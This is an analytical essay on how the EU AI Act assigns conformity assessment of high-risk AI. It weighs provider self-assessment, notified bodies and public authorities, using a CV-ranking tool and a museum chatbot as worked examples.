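The 2020 draft gave complainants stronger protection than the AI Act does, because it required the supervisory authority to assess a system whenever a breach was suspected. Under the AI Act, a job applicant who suspects that CV-screening software discriminated against her can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the complaint alone does not oblige it to assess the software. This lets the authority concentrate on the most serious risks, but the applicant may never find out whether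 she was treated fairly.

Her complaint would normally go to a national authority, because a company that builds CV software on another firm's model falls outside the AI Office's exclusive responsibility. If the fault lay in the model, the national authority would need the AI Office's help. The Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office about its provider, but gives an individual applicant no equivalent right.

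## Who should check an AI system: public supervisor, provider or notified body

An applicant can complain about a ranking only after the software has made it. García del Blanco also wanted a public authority to examine high-risk AI before it was used. Under the AI Act, the provider usually does this check itself. Notified bodies examine some biometric systems and the AI in certain regulated products. A public authority replaces them only for some biometric systems, such as those made for the police.

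### Who decides that a system is high-risk

The provider also decides, at least initially, whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo outside assessment under certain EU laws. Software that analyses medical scans is an example. AI is also generally high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

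A provider can still conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system and show it to a national authority on request, but it doesn't need approval. AI that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing people's personal data automatically to evaluate, for example, their performance at work.

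In 2020, Parliament wanted an outside authority to decide whether a system was high-risk, but its draft did not explain how the authority would find out about new systems. The AI Act partly solves that problem by requiring providers to register systems on its high-risk list even if they consider them exempt (*Article 49 Registration*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). Authorities can search the EU database for doubtful cases, reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. However, the database will not help them find providers that ignored the question and never registered.

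The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of AI systems that are and aren't high-risk. It missed the deadline, and consultation on a draft ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### Who carries out the assessment

The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. *Article 43* determines who checks this.

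| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Outside certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment | The provider | None |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Only from a notified body, for up to four years |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | Up to four years |
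| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | Up to five years, if a notified body is involved |
| AI that is not high-risk | Nobody | None |

The Act calls a provider's assessment of its own system internal control. The provider checks its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the AI) and compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements. It does not have to send the results to anyone for approval.

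The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. Springlex's *Article 47 EU declaration of conformity* shows that each high-risk system needs one. The provider also adds the CE marking, which can be digital if the product is only software. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number appears beside the marking, but few buyers are likely to know what the number means.

Most listed systems also go into the EU database. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the provider submits its declaration and the instructions for use, and the public can see most entries.

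A notified body goes further than this paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can inspect the training data and run its own tests. Its certificate can be renewed after a new assessment. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 44*, the body can also suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer complies. Providers can appeal. The 2020 draft set no expiry date for certificates and included no withdrawal power or appeal procedure.

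The Act comes close to García del Blanco's model when a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. A market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body and may later have to investigate a system it approved, which is the same conflict of interest as in the 2020 draft.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

A testing organisation applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. The authority checks that the organisation has competent staff, protects confidential information and is independent of the companies it assesses. Many applicants have a certificate from their national accreditation body, a public authority that evaluates testing organisations. The notifying authority then informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within two weeks, or two months for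 an organisation without a certificate, the organisation can start work.

A notified body's approval covers only certain kinds of AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced codes to specify which kinds, with separate codes for remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, and others for technologies such as generative AI. An organisation that knows how to test face recognition therefore needs separate approval to assess software that claims to detect emotions.

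The Omnibus also makes it easier for existing assessors of medical devices, lifts and similar products to start assessing AI. They can submit a single application if the product law provides for one. They may also assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already verified their independence and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

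### The CV tool and the museum chatbot under the Act

The company that sells CV-ranking software cannot claim the exemption, because ranking applicants involves profiling them. Its software is high-risk, and Article 43 requires the company to assess it through internal control. The company cannot get a notified body's certificate under the Act. It could hire a private auditor, but the auditor's report would not replace the company's own assessment.

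The company would have to test the software for bias and decide for itself which differences between groups it could justify. It would be allowed to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, if it could not detect the bias in any other way. After the assessment it would sign the declaration, add the CE marking and register the software.

A company that retrains its software every few months does not need a new assessment for changes it planned and documented at the start. It does need one if an unplanned change affects compliance or if the software's purpose changes. This rule is much clearer than anything in the 2020 draft, although it gives companies a reason to describe their planned changes as broadly as possible.

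The museum chatbot is not high-risk, so nobody has to assess it before it goes into service. The transparency duties in Article 50 still apply, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The provider must design the chatbot so that visitors know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers whose chatbots were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

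Providers can sign a code of practice on marking AI-generated content. According to the European Commission, those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by another method, and market surveillance authorities judge whether their method is adequate.

The chatbot's maker cannot apply for an official certificate. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 95 Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements* covers the closest alternative, a code of conduct through which companies can apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to AI that is not high-risk. The AI Office and member states must encourage such codes. Joining one may show good intentions, but a museum comparing suppliers would learn less from it than from a certificate issued after an independent test.

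### Why the Commission chose self-assessment

In the impact assessment published with its April 2021 proposal, the Commission compared several policies, from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk AI and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

Under the label option, the requirements would have applied only to companies that chose to join. A company whose recruitment software was likely to fail could have stayed out, so a label alone would have done little for the people most at risk. This is a good argument against replacing the high-risk rules with a label, but a weaker one against offering a label alongside them, as both the White Paper and Parliament had suggested.

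The Commission favoured self-assessment mainly for practical reasons. It argued that AI was changing quickly and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop, so internal checks before sale, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, seemed a reasonable way to start. In the memorandum to its proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500.

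Recital 125 of the final Act gives a similar reason. It accepts that high-risk AI needs a suitable form of third-party assessment, but limits it "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience is in product safety and AI poses different risks. For example, a lift inspector who can test brakes may not know how to test software for discrimination.

The Commission can adopt a delegated act extending assessment by notified bodies to recruitment and the other listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council could block the delegated act.

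### Can providers be trusted to check themselves?

A provider that finds a serious problem in its own software may have to delay a launch and lose sales. It also chooses the tests, so even an honest provider may miss problems.

Supporters of self-assessment can reply that the provider knows its system best and is legally responsible for it. The provider must keep its documentation for inspection, and if it breaches its duties, it can be fined as much as a provider of general-purpose AI models. But fines deter companies only if they expect authorities to find breaches. A rejected applicant rarely sees how the software ranked other applicants, and most member states were late in naming their authorities.

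The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet, so companies have no compliance record under the Act. New York City is a partial comparison. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students examine 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires.

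Those figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in hiring decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders could not tell an exempt employer from one that was ignoring the law. The study is therefore more relevant to self-classification than to the quality of self-assessment, and it supports the AI Act's requirement that providers document and register their exemptions.

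### Can private assessors be trusted?

Sending every high-risk system to a notified body would not remove the financial interest, because the provider chooses the body and pays it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors hired on such terms. An assessor with a reputation for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient competitor.

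Checks by a notified body can fail badly. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid it from inspectors, although a German notified body had approved its quality management system. An AI provider could similarly present good procedures and selected test results, so it is important that inspectors have access to the data and the system itself.

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had another team repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a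 plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than discrimination. Still, the results suggest that private auditors can do honest work if the audited company doesn't control their income and someone checks their reports.

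The European Union adopted part of this approach in the Omnibus. The AI Office is now responsible for outside assessments of the high-risk systems that it alone supervises, which will mostly be biometric AI. The Commission must assign these assessments to notified bodies acting on its behalf, and can withdraw the task from one that performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it. Extending this system to recruitment software would address much of the criticism without requiring a public authority to do every test.

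Jacobs and colleagues also object to the Act's reliance on existing product laws. Whether AI in a product counts as high-risk depends partly on whether those laws require an outside assessor, and they argue that this classification neglects risks specific to AI. A talking toy, for instance, might manipulate a child without being physically dangerous. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which evaluates private assessors, so they know the system well but may be inclined to think better assessment can solve its problems.

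The Omnibus does the opposite in some respects. AI used only for convenience or to improve performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Manufacturers may also still assess their own products where the relevant product law allows it, if they apply standards that also cover all the AI requirements.

### Could public authorities do the work?

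The main advantage of García del Blanco's design is that a public supervisor does not need to keep customers and can consider people who never signed a contract with the provider. But his authorities would have had to assess every high-risk system in eight sectors on top of their other tasks, while competing with technology companies for many of the same experts.

An understaffed authority would probably have had to choose between long delays and superficial checks. Notified bodies can use their fees to hire more staff when demand rises, but public authorities could charge fees too, and both recruit from the same small pool of experts. Limited capacity is therefore a strong reason to introduce outside assessment gradually, but a weaker reason to prefer private assessors permanently.

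An authority could also assess a sample of systems before sale, concentrating on uses such as recruitment, where victims are unlikely to notice the harm. Neither the 2020 draft nor the AI Act provides for this.

### Private certification marks

The lack of an official certificate leaves room for private ones. EU trade mark law has allowed certification marks since 2017. The owner sets the criteria and lets others who meet them use the mark, but may not sell the certified goods or services itself. An organisation could offer such a mark for museum chatbots without any change to the AI Act.

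The engineering association IEEE already runs a programme called CertifAIEd, which assesses AI against criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. In 2022 the German technical association VDE published a specification for a label that grades qualities such as transparency and privacy separately, from A to G, similar to the labels on household appliances. A buyer could see, for example, that a chatbot scored well on transparency but poorly on privacy.

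Companies can choose whichever private mark is easiest to get, and buyers may mistake an ethical mark for proof of legal compliance. An official scheme could reduce both problems, but it would need public money or fees, and someone would still have to decide what counts as fair. Competing marks at least let organisations try different methods before the EU settles on one.

### The delay to December 2027

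Self-assessment depends on harmonised standards, which are late. In November 2025 the European Commission reported that standards for the high-risk requirements were lacking and that member states were slow to designate assessment bodies. The final Omnibus still gave late standards as a reason for postponing the duties.

The rules for listed uses, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. AI in machinery will follow requirements under machinery law, which the Commission must have in force by the same day. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are not ready. Providers of recruitment software would then have to assess themselves without agreed methods. Every provider of high-risk biometric AI would need a notified body unless the Commission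 had issued its own technical specifications.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and only delay the rules, because the demands on high-risk AI remain excessive. The delay may still be useful if standards bodies and authorities finish their work. It disadvantages people such as job applicants, who must wait another 16 months for the new protections.

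If the CV software is lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027, the company can keep selling the same version without any conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Software intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same, but the Act sets no deadline for unchanged software sold only to private employers.
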